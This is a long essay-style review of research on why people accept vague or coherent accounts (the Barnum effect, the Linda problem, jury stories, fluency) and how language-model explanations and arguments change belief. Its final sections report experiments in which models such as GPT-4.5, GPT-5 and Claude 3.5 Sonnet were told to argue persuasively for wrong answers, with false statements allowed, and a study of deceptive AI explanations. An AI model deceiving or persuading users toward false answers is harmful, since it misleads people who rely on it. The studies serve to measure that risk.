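Language models have scored well on many tests in mathematics and programming, including difficult ones. Software can grade these tests by comparing a model's answer with the known solution, or by running a program the model wrote and checking its results. Because the scores do not depend on a sympathetic reader, they are evidence against the strong form of the argument, that the intelligence people see in a model exists only in their own minds.

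Subjective validation cannot explain these scores, because they do not depend on a user's impression. Solving problems does not show that a model understands anything as a person does, but it does show competence, so the strong form of the argument, that models have no such competence, is false.

Part of the problem is that Bjarnason's essay uses "statistically generic" ambiguously. It applies the phrase to a chatbot's answers because the model produces a likely continuation of the user's text, but a likely continuation of a very specific text can be very specific. If a user pastes in a spreadsheet formula with a bracket missing after the third term, a likely reply is that a bracket is missing there. That reply would be wrong for almost every other formula, so it is unlike a Barnum statement, which is true of almost everyone.

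The older research doesn't support every step of the comparison either. Bjarnason emphasized the setting and people's beliefs about the source, but in the studies that Dickson and Kelly reviewed, people accepted general descriptions from fellow students and computers about as readily as from psychologists.

The argument still holds for statements the user can't easily check. The user with the spreadsheet can add the bracket and see whether the formula works. She has no similar test when a chatbot tells her that she puts other people's needs first, that her husband withdraws because he is afraid of conflict, or that her business plan connects two fields people rarely consider together. The last statement fits most business plans people show a chatbot. Her own sense of recognition is often the only evidence she has, and Forer's experiment showed how easily it misleads people. A model may be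 excellent at mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers and still produce only general statements about her marriage.

### When people rate what a model says about them

In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) tested whether people believe invented predictions more when the predictions seem to come from an AI. Their 238 participants completed sham astrology and personality assessments and played a simulated investment game. They then read invented predictions about their own investing, attributed to an AI, to astrology and to personality psychology. Half received favourable predictions and half unfavourable ones.

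Women with a bachelor's degree who received favourable predictions, the reference group in the statistical analysis, gave the AI prediction an estimated validity rating of 5.1 out of 7. Ratings were about 0.7 points lower for astrology and about the same for personality psychology. Unfavourable predictions were rated 1.2 points lower than favourable ones, whatever their supposed source, which fits the older findings on flattery. People with a more analytic thinking style were not reliably more sceptical.

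Lee and colleagues also found that people who believed the astrological predictions tended to believe the AI ones, and took this as a sign that trust in AI resembles superstition. But this pattern could also arise because each participant answered the same questions about three sources, and some people give higher ratings than others. The clearer result is that people found fictitious predictions convincing. The experiment included no well-founded predictions, so it can't show whether people would have rated those higher.

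A study of personal narratives written by ChatGPT has the opposite problem. Twenty-six adults each recorded 50 passing thoughts over two days. The researchers gave ChatGPT-4 these thoughts and demographic details, and asked it for a narrative of each person's life. Twenty-five of the 26 rated their narrative as mostly or completely accurate, and 19 said they had learned something about themselves. The researchers concluded that the narratives were accurate.

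This may be true, but Forer's students were nearly as satisfied with a page from an astrology book. Participants rated only the narrative written for them. Without ratings of a narrative written for somebody else, the study can't separate accuracy from the Barnum effect, because both would produce high ratings. The participants had also selected themselves, much as Bjarnason's argument would suggest. Some came through a website about happiness, and only 31 of the 95 who began the study went on to record their thoughts.

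Another result suggests that generality may play a role. The researchers gave the narratives back to ChatGPT and asked it to write 25 thoughts that the person described might have. Only 14 of the 26 participants rated these as mostly or completely accurate. Individual thoughts are more specific than a life story, so they have more chances to be wrong. But they were also guesses based on an earlier guess, which alone could have made them less accurate.

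The researchers could easily add the missing control by giving each person two narratives, their own and a stranger's, and asking which one is theirs. If the narratives contained nothing individual, about 13 of 26 people would choose correctly, and the chance of 18 or more doing so would be less than 4 per cent. The researchers would have to remove obvious clues such as a job or a sister's name, because recognising these would show only that the model had copied them.

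Psychologists have tested older methods of describing personality by asking people to pick their real description over a bogus one. In one experiment, participants gave high accuracy ratings to both profiles from a standard personality questionnaire and astrological charts. They then picked out their real profile more often than chance, but could not pick out their real chart. Only the choice between descriptions distinguished the useful method from the useless one.

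### Why some hits are real

Researchers can also avoid the Barnum effect by not showing people the description at all. In research summarised in the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind*, models read video diaries or recorded thoughts from more than 160 people and answered a personality questionnaire as each person would. The models' scores agreed with people's self-ratings about as well as ratings by friends and family do in published research, or better. The scores also predicted people's stress and whether they had received a mental health diagnosis.

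The Barnum effect cannot explain this agreement, which depends on the model giving, for example, higher anxiety scores to people who rate themselves as more anxious. A model that gave everyone the same plausible scores would show no such agreement, even if each person accepted their scores as accurate. So ordinary writing and speech contain information about the individual, and models can extract some of it. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) extends the claim to chatbots, using GPT-4 to score people's personalities from transcripts of their conversations with it.

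Stored memory gives a chatbot more of this material. Usually, the software keeps a summary of earlier conversations and adds it to the text the model receives before the user's next message. The model itself does not change. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) built one of the experimental chatbots in *Tailored to you* this way, updating each participant's summary at the end of every day.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot on Monday that she lent her brother money and hasn't dared to ask for it back. On Thursday she asks it why her family exhausts her, and it brings up the loan. That reply would be wrong for nearly every other user, but it shows only that the program had a record of Monday's conversation. If she has forgotten mentioning the loan, she may mistake the reply for insight. Psychics do the equivalent in hot reading, when they research a client beforehand.

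The chatbot may then add that she finds it hard to ask for what she is owed. That could be a fair inference from the loan or a statement most people would accept, and the accurate detail just before it makes it harder to tell which. Dickson and Kelly mention a suggestion that one or two strikingly accurate statements may lead people to accept the rest of a description, but they present this as something to investigate.

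A summary can also turn specific information into general statements. For another of their chatbots, Akbulut and colleagues had a model convert participants' answers to an intake survey into ordinary language. A score on a scale called "need for cognition" could become "likes mental challenges", and 4 out of 5 on another scale became "often stays on task". A score can be compared with other people's, but most people would probably say they often stay on task. Forer had complained in 1949 that because people differ in how much of a trait they have, a description that leaves out the amount no longer distinguishes them.

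Akbulut and colleagues assigned 992 people to discuss relationships for five days with a chatbot that had memory, the survey summary or neither. How competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed depended more on repeated use than on what it knew about the person, but personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information. Over five days, at least, people's impression of the chatbot depended less on what it got right about them than the comparison with a psychic would suggest.

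## Why a coherent story seems more probable than it is

A Barnum statement wins agreement by being so general that it is probably true, but a story can win agreement through details that make it less likely to be true. Under the conjunction rule of probability, A and B together cannot be more probable than A alone, so the longer explanation of why the bakery had shut, for example, could not be more probable than the shorter one.

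Long accounts lose probability quickly. Suppose a parcel has not arrived and a friend offers an explanation. It left the warehouse late, so it missed Friday's van, so it spent the weekend in a depot, so the driver brought it on Monday when nobody was home, so he left it with a neighbour. If each step is 80 per cent likely given the steps before it, the chance that the whole account is true is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33,

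or 33 per cent. The first step alone had a chance of 80 per cent. For the whole account to have an even chance, each step would have to be about 87 per cent likely. Yet the full account can be more convincing than the bare remark that the parcel left late, because each step explains the next and the last one explains why there is no parcel on the doorstep.

### The Linda problem

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested whether people follow the conjunction rule. Their best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The researchers asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent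 chose the second, which can't be more probable than the first because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Tversky and Kahneman argue that people answer by judging how well Linda matches each description, a shortcut they call the representativeness heuristic. Linda doesn't sound like a bank teller, but she sounds like a feminist, so adding feminism improves the match. When other students ranked a list of statements by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group, their average ranking was almost identical to the ranking by probability. When the researchers described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule.

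They then tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to make people notice the mistake.

| Version of the problem | Participants | Share who broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate them, with "bank teller" changed to "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
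| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses | 36% |

Training in statistics helped only when the two statements were easy to compare. When they appeared in a list of eight, 85 per cent of doctoral students in decision science still ranked "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller".

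Medical expertise did not help either. The researchers gave 103 physicians short cases, including one about a woman with a blood clot in her lungs. In direct comparisons, an average of 91 per cent ranked a typical symptom combined with a rare one, such as shortness of breath with partial paralysis, as more likely than the rare symptom alone. When the researchers asked 62 of the physicians how they had read the rare symptom alone, 60 said they had assumed the patient could have other symptoms too. The ranking would be reasonable if "partial paralysis" meant "partial paralysis and nothing else", but their answers make that reading unlikely to explain it.

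### Adding a cause

The extra detail in the Linda problem fits the person, but in most stories such details also explain what happened. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems concerns Mr P., a mild-mannered importer with a conviction for smuggling, who is again under police investigation. Students ranked four possible findings by probability. One was that he had killed an employee, and for half of the students this finding included a motive, which was to stop the employee talking to the police. Students who saw the motive ranked the killing as more likely, although the motive rules out killings from revenge or in self-defence. Half of them placed it above the possibility that Mr P. was a drug addict, compared with 23 per cent of those who saw no motive.

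In similar problems, a motive tended to raise readers' probability estimates when it explained the act reasonably well, seemed fairly likely in itself and would not have occurred to them immediately. Readers are therefore most at risk of overestimating a story's probability when they have just heard an explanation they hadn't thought of.

Professional forecasters made the same error in July 1982, when Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The first group's average estimate was 0.14 per cent, and the second's was 0.47 per cent. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken the first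 to mean "suspension but no invasion".

Tversky and Kahneman suspect that people judging the probability that a cause and its effect will both happen are drawn towards a larger number, the probability of the effect if the cause happens. Suppose an invasion has a 1 per cent chance and would lead to a suspension of diplomatic relations 40 per cent of the time. The chance of both is 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.4 per cent, but a forecaster who pictures the invasion may have the 40 per cent in mind.

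The higher estimate was not necessarily the worse one. The forecasters who read only about a suspension may have failed to think of Poland, and so guessed too low. The inconsistency between the two averages does not by itself show which one to correct. A scenario can remind people how something might happen and still be a poor guide to how likely it is.

### What "probable" means

The psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer thought that many of these people were not making a reasoning mistake. In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (1999), they note that "probable" can also mean "plausible" or "believable" in everyday speech. Listeners normally assume that what a speaker tells them is relevant, but Linda's life story is irrelevant if the researcher wants a mathematical probability, because no one can be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. People therefore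 conclude that the researcher wants to know which statement makes more sense given the description, and the feminist bank teller is a good answer to that question.

To test this, they gave 18 students in Munich the problem and then asked them to explain "probability" to someone who did not know the word. Fifteen broke the conjunction rule. Of the students' 39 explanations, only seven were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 who broke the rule gave no mathematical explanation. In another experiment, some students first rated how typical a bank teller Linda was, which gave the description a purpose. The share breaking the rule fell from 88 to 59 per cent, and from 82 to 27 per cent among students thinking aloud.

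Asking for counts had a larger effect. Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked students to imagine 200 women like Linda and estimate how many were bank tellers and how many were bank tellers active in the feminist movement. None of 20 students gave the second group the higher number in one study, and three of 23 did in another. Tversky and Kahneman had already found a similar effect. When they asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent of students gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many out of 100 men, 25 per cent did.

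The two sides agreed that counting helps but disagreed about why. Tversky and Kahneman thought it makes people see that one group lies inside the other, while Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought "how many" is just less ambiguous than "how probable". Hertwig and Gigerenzer kept the 200 women but asked students for the probability that Linda, picked at random from them, was a bank teller and the probability that she was a feminist bank teller. This time, 67 per cent still broke the rule. The result favours Hertwig and Gigerenzer's explanation, though part of the usual gap between the two formats comes from asking people to estimate numbers instead of ranking statements.

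Ambiguity does not explain everything, since the bet on Linda never mentioned probability and 56 per cent still chose the worse bet. Tversky and Kahneman also offered students $25 if the sequence they picked appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The choices included red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green at the front. The longer sequence cannot appear without the shorter one, but it has a more typical share of greens, and 65 per cent of the students playing for real money chose it. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that students may have thought they were betting on the number of reds and greens, regardless of order, which would make the longer sequence the better bet.

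### When nobody sees both versions

Outside a laboratory, people rarely hear the same story with and without a detail, so it matters whether counting still protects them when each person sees only one version. Kahneman and Hertwig disagreed about this and ran experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as referee. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001), the three asked some groups how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, and others how many were both bank tellers and feminists.

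Hertwig worried that the word "and" was ambiguous. "We invited friends and colleagues" usually means everyone who was either, and someone who reads "bank tellers and feminists" that way is right to give a higher number than for bank tellers alone. He expected the effect to disappear with the wording "bank tellers and are feminists". The experiments also varied the number of filler items (other groups to estimate, such as high school teachers).

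Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues later repeated the test with 1,032 Americans and no filler items (*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, 2021). The table gives the average estimates out of 100.

| Experiment | Bank tellers | "and" | "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues, one filler item | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Mellers and colleagues, no filler items | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
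| Mellers and colleagues, five filler items, ranked first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, no filler items | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Hertwig's wording removed the effect in only one of the four experiments, and a much larger replication of that experiment found the effect again, at about half a standard deviation. The "and are" column matters because a few misreadings could produce the whole effect in the "and" column. In the replication, people estimated that about 58 of 100 women like Linda were feminists. If one person in five had read "and" as "or" and answered 58, while everyone else answered 10, the average would have been 19.6. But if misreadings had caused the effect, the clearer "and are" wording should have lowered the average, and it did not.

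The effect does not appear with every description. Both teams also described James, a rebellious college dropout from a family of artists, and asked about Republicans and artists. Mellers and colleagues found no effect for James in their first experiment, and in the replication people estimated slightly fewer Republican artists than Republicans.

The 85 per cent figure is a poor measure of how badly people reason, because it depends heavily on the wording. People can apply the conjunction rule when they see both statements and think in numbers. But when they see only one statement, some well-chosen details still raise their estimates, even if the question is only about counting.

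### Stories in the jury room

Jurors hear days of testimony in an order set by the witnesses, with gaps where nobody saw what happened or the rules of evidence exclude something. Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, proposed that jurors build a story from this testimony, learn the possible verdicts from the judge and choose the verdict that fits the story best. This story model is the most popular psychological theory of jury decisions, according to the Open University's *Jury decision making*.

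In the model, a story is coherent if it is complete, consistent and plausible. A complete story has the parts people expect in an account of human action, including a triggering event, a goal, an action and its consequences. A consistent story does not contradict itself, and a plausible one resembles things the juror knows or can imagine happening. Jurors are most confident when only one coherent story is available.

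People also fill in missing parts of a story. In *What's the story?*, Hastie (2008) had 20 students think aloud as they decided whether companies should pay punitive damages. Fifteen relied mainly on a chronological story, and participants often explained a company's actions by inferring a motive, usually greed. Only one student fully considered every element of the legal test.

Earlier experiments had shown that jurors who reached different verdicts told different stories, and tended to "recognise" statements that fit their own story even when nobody had made them at the trial. But those jurors might have chosen a verdict first and then invented a story to justify it. Pennington and Hastie therefore changed how easily people could build each story and measured the effect on verdicts.

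In one experiment, 130 students heard a recorded summary of a real murder trial, with 50 prosecution statements followed by 50 defence statements. All the students heard the same statements, but each side's were arranged either in story order, following the events as they had happened, or in the order witnesses had given them. The table shows the share of students who voted to convict.

| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
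|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Changing the order alone moved the conviction rate by as much as 47 percentage points. Each group had only about 32 people, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large. When both sides used the same order, the conviction rates were 59 and 63 per cent.

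Part of the effect could be reasonable, because a juror cannot use evidence she has not understood. Forgetting is a less likely explanation, since the same researchers later found that people remembered the evidence equally well whether or not it was easy to turn into a story. The participants were also students who listened to a recording and could not discuss the case. A real jury might reconstruct the sequence of events together, and a good lawyer would do it for them in a closing speech.

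Hastie describes research by McKenzie, Lee and Chen in which people were more likely to convict after a weak prosecution case if the defence answered with a weak story than if it offered none. This may be partly sensible, because a juror who hears a poor explanation can reasonably suspect that the defence had no better one.

This tempts lawyers to fill gaps with guesses about motive or method. Tversky and Kahneman observe that such guesses may strengthen a case by making it more coherent, "although such additions can only lower probability".

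### Getting lost in a story

A story can also change beliefs when nobody presents it as evidence. Psychologists use the term narrative transportation for absorption in a story, with attention, imagination and feeling all focused on its events. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), Melanie Green and Timothy Brock had students read about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed agreed more with beliefs the story implied, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. They also marked fewer passages as seeming false. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made little difference.

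One murder, real or invented, is almost no evidence about how dangerous psychiatric patients are in general. But the link between absorption and belief is mostly a correlation, and readers who already feared such patients may have found the story more gripping. Experiments that assign some people to read a story and others to read none give a better estimate of its effect. In a 2016 meta-analysis of such experiments, Kurt Braddock and James Dillard found average correlations of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that matched it, and 0.19 for attitudes.

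A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. With an effect of this size, about 63 per cent of people who read a story would agree with its message more than the typical person who hadn't read it, compared with 50 per cent if stories had no effect. That is a modest difference, and it doesn't show that stories persuade better than other material. A 2015 meta-analysis by Simon Zebregs and colleagues compared stories with statistics directly and found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions.

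### Ease and the feeling of truth

A well-told story is usually easy to follow, and this ease, called processing fluency, has its own effect. It often accompanies fluent writing, but it also depends on how familiar the material is. A well-written page on pension law can be hard for a newcomer to follow, while a clumsy advertising slogan becomes easy to process after many repetitions.

Repetition is the simplest way to make a statement easier to process. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate how likely various statements were to be true, in three sessions two weeks apart. Ratings rose for the statements repeated in every session but not for the new ones. Many later experiments have found this illusory truth effect. A 2010 meta-analysis by Alice Dechêne and colleagues put its average size between 0.4 and 0.5 standard deviations.

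Lisa Fazio and colleagues tested whether the effect occurs even when people know the right answer in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015). They used false statements such as one that gave "sari" as the name of the pleated skirt Scots wear. Participants saw some statements twice, rated how true they were and later took a test of what they knew. Repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who could give the right answer on the test, so they did not always use what they knew. A statement can become more believable and still seem false, however, so the result does not mean that repetition can convince people of anything.

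Familiarity is often a sensible guide to truth. A question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so people may well meet the true one more often. A claim that several people have checked separately also deserves more confidence than one that nobody has checked. People go wrong when a statement feels familiar or easy to process for reasons unrelated to its truth, such as having read the same sentence twice in one experiment.

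People can discount how easy a statement is to process if they know where that ease comes from. Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh found in 2000 that people thought "Woes unite foes" described human behaviour more accurately than "Woes unite enemies", but the rhyme's advantage shrank when participants were told to separate a saying's content from its poetic quality. People can even learn to treat ease as a sign that a statement is false. After Christian Unkelbach (2007) trained participants on statements in which the easier ones were usually false, they judged easy statements as less true.

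Ease also makes a statement seem truer only when other statements are harder to process. Dechêne and colleagues found that repetition made statements seem truer when people judged a mixture of old and new ones, but not when every statement was equally familiar. Nadia Brashier and colleagues found in 2020 that repetition no longer swayed people who had judged the truth of each statement when they first read it, provided they knew enough to recognise the false ones. Judging early did not help with statements they knew nothing about.

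### Feeling that one understands

An explanation can also seem better than it is because people overestimate how much they have understood. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote out step by step how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell because they discovered gaps they had not noticed. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth.

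The illusion was much weaker for other kinds of knowledge, including the capitals of countries and the plots of films. Someone who can't remember how a film ends usually knows that she can't. But she may remember that a key lifts some pins in a lock and not notice that she has no idea why this lets the cylinder turn. A feeling of understanding is therefore least reliable for explanations of how things work.

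The basic finding has held up better than one of its best-known applications. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that asking people to explain how a political policy would work made them less sure they understood it and more moderate in their views. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiments in 2021, trying to explain a policy again lowered people's reported understanding but did not make their political views more moderate.

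Irrelevant technical detail can make a poor explanation more satisfying. For *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues wrote good and bad explanations of psychological findings. The bad ones mostly restated the finding. Half of each kind also mentioned a brain region, which added nothing to the logic. People without training in neuroscience and students on a neuroscience course found the bad explanations noticeably more satisfying when they mentioned the brain, but experts did not.

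Later studies have confirmed a weaker version of this. Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found in 2015 that superfluous neuroscience again made explanations more appealing, but that pictures of brains added nothing. Robert Michael and colleagues had found in ten experiments published in 2013 that a brain image did little or nothing to make a claim more persuasive. Elizabeth Bennett and Paul McLaughlin's 2024 meta-analysis of 60 experiments found a mild overall effect. It was stronger for how satisfied people felt than for how convinced they were, so superfluous neuroscience may increase readers' enjoyment of an explanation more than their belief in it.

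### When coherence is evidence

Coherence is relevant to whether an account is true. Real events have causes and do not contradict one another, so a contradiction in an account means at least part of it is false. People also have reason to believe a good scientific theory partly because it connects facts that had seemed unrelated. How much such a connection supports an account depends on whether the facts are independent of the person telling it.

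Suppose three drivers who have never met each report that a green van caused an accident. Each would report a green van 60 per cent of the time if there was one, and 3 per cent of the time if there wasn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 20. If the reports are independent, the combined ratio is 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000. Even if only one accident in 1,000 involves a green van, the probability that this one did is about 89 per cent. If two of the drivers repeated what the first had told them, their accounts would agree just as well, but the combined ratio would be only 20 and the probability about 2 per cent.

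Detail can be valuable too, because a specific account gives people more to check. As Tversky and Kahneman note, a hypothesis must have some chance of being wrong to be of much value, and a forecast that inflation will be between 6 and 9 per cent can be more useful than a safer one of 3 to 12. The friend's account of the missing parcel started with a 33 per cent chance of being true. If the tracking record confirms the first three steps, only two uncertain ones remain, and the chance rises to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. Knocking on the neighbour's door would resolve most of the remaining uncertainty.

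Coherence is weak evidence that an account is true when its author could have made any account coherent. If a skilled lawyer can write a convincing story for 95 per cent of guilty clients and 95 per cent of innocent ones, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a juror can infer nothing about guilt from the quality of the story. She has to look at which parts rest on facts the lawyer could not choose. The same applies to a language model that can write an equally smooth case for either answer.

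## How model explanations and arguments change what people believe

A language model can argue as fluently for a wrong answer as for a right one, so researchers can have it do both and measure how often people follow each argument. Most of these experiments use questions with known answers, which lets the researchers tell whether people who changed their minds moved to the right answer.

### Longer explanations and confidence

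In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to the answer it chose. Users don't normally see this probability. The 301 American participants each read 40 answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a small version of GPT-4o had given to exam or trivia questions, along with the model's explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

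The researchers then took pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and checked how often the right one had received the higher confidence. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. The figure was 75 to 78 per cent for the models' own probabilities, but only about 59 or 60 per cent for people who had read the usual explanations. The probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

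People also overestimated how often the models were right on the exam questions, partly because of how the questions were selected. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so the models answered only 50 to 63 per cent of them correctly. Someone who reasonably expected a chatbot to do as well as it usually does would have been overconfident on these questions.

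That excuse does not apply to the second experiment, which varied the explanation's length and how sure it sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the test with pairs, they scored 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with none, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

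People were also much less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the wording reflected the model's probabilities, people's confidence came closer to the models' accuracy.

### Explanations for false answers

An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,192 participants and 23,840 judgements. Misleading verdicts from an AI changed people's beliefs more when they came with explanations, and these false explanations were more persuasive than honest ones.

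False reasons may work better than true ones because an invented explanation can include whatever sounds best, without having to fit the facts. Another possibility is that people were already inclined to believe many of the true claims, so their belief in them had less room to increase. That would produce the same result even if readers found both kinds of explanation equally convincing.

### Advisers that are always wrong

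A person who uses a chatbot every day has a chance to learn how reliable it is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test how well people do this. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were in each answer. For one question, they had to decide whether a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. Participants in the first two experiments got 49 per cent right, about what guessing would give.

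Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first four conversations, the adviser established a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the main measure was how often the participant switched to its answer.

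The adviser was usually a language model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. Its instructions were to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, and they explicitly allowed it to give false information. Participants knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" that might not always be correct, and that they should think critically about what it told them. The first three experiments used 123, 128 and 420 undergraduates at one American university. The fourth used 386 adults recruited online, some of whom played the adviser.

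The table shows how often people adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. In experiment 3, some participants saw only a hint stating which answer was correct, with no conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | Participants learned the right answer after each question | Adviser previously always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, model | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
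| 2, model | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, model | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, model | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, hint only | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, hint only | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, model | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, person | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The percentages differ so much between experiments mainly because the fifth question did. In experiments 1 and 2 it was one the participant had been least sure about, with an average confidence of 21 to 23 per cent. Many people would change such an answer if they simply thought about it again. Jones and colleagues estimated the chance of this as

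(1 − confidence) / 2,

which is about 40 per cent for someone who is 21 per cent confident. In experiment 3, the fifth question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 per cent on average. The chance of switching without persuasion was then under 3 per cent, so a model that changed 38 or 48 per cent of these answers was having a very large effect. It was also wrong every time.

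When participants learned the right answer after each question, they followed a model with a good record far more often than one with a bad record. Without this feedback, the model's record had no reliable effect. The unhelpful model's lead in experiment 3, 48 per cent to 38, is small enough to be chance, so it does not show that people preferred bad advice.

In experiment 1, even with feedback, people followed the model's advice 61 per cent of the time when it had just been wrong four times. Whether that was unreasonable depends on how much they trusted it at the start. If a participant begins with no idea how accurate the model is, the formula used earlier for the animals' good and bad acts puts her estimate after four wrong answers at (0 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 17 per cent, and she should ignore its advice. But if her experience with similar chatbots counts as ten earlier correct answers, her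 estimate is (10 + 1) / (14 + 2), or 69 per cent. If she is only 60 per cent sure of her own answer, the model still seems more likely to be right.

Initial trust seems to have been high, since people in experiment 4 accepted a model's answer in 83 per cent of first conversations in which it disagreed with them. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in models starts high and is "lost rather than gained". But when they compared conversations in which the model was equally likely to be right, in an exploratory analysis, a good record raised its success from 74 to 90 per cent. The increase was not statistically reliable in another version of the analysis.

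### Why people missed the errors

Even without feedback, participants in experiment 2 rejected the always-wrong model's answers more often than the always-right model's during the first four conversations. Afterwards they also estimated that the always-right model had made fewer mistakes. But in the fifth conversation they trusted the two equally. People seem able to doubt a particular answer without concluding that its source is unreliable.

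The design also made that conclusion hard to reach. Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that each participant had confidently answered two correctly and two incorrectly. They also had every adviser agree with the participant on two questions and disagree on two. A participant who judged the adviser by her own answers would therefore score the adviser two out of four, whether it was always right or always wrong.

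People can often judge an adviser from the advice itself. In an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger, participants estimated the dates of historical events and could recognise poor advisers without being told the answers. An adviser who dates the American constitution to 1450, for example, is clearly unreliable. Chatbot users who know a subject well can spot bad advice in the same way, but people often consult chatbots about things they don't know.

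Feedback can be missing for other reasons too. A person who follows a chatbot's advice about a job application and doesn't get the job can't tell whether the advice was bad or another candidate was better. Advice about her diet may take years to prove wrong, and an explanation of why her sister stopped calling may never be tested. Participants in the experiment got instant, authoritative corrections, which is better feedback than most people get. But nobody paid them for right answers, and someone with money or health at stake might check more carefully.

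### Models against people

Across all conversations in experiment 4, participants ended up with the adviser's answer 83 per cent of the time when the adviser was a model and 65 per cent when it was another participant. These figures include conversations in which participant and adviser agreed from the start. On first questions where they disagreed, the figures were 83 per cent for a model and 50 per cent for another participant.

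The human advisers were amateurs arguing for assigned answers on difficult subjects, and on about half the questions the assigned answer differed from their own. Their typical message was 56 characters long, compared with 237 for the model. Even when they were defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations. One explained that the helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity". A good record barely helped them, perhaps because explanations like this damaged the credibility they had earned. The comparison shows that GPT-5 was more persuasive than an ordinary person with little preparation, which is a lower standard than being more persuasive than a physics teacher.

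In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders for success and quiz takers for correct answers. Of the 888 people who took the ten-question quiz, 180 worked alone and the rest chatted online with either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or a wrong one. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

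People chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59.9 per cent for human persuaders. Claude's lead was about 3 percentage points when it argued for right answers and 10 when it argued for wrong ones. People's scores rose when Claude argued for right answers and fell when it argued for wrong ones.

| Partner | Correct when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
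|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |
| Paid person | 78% | 62% |

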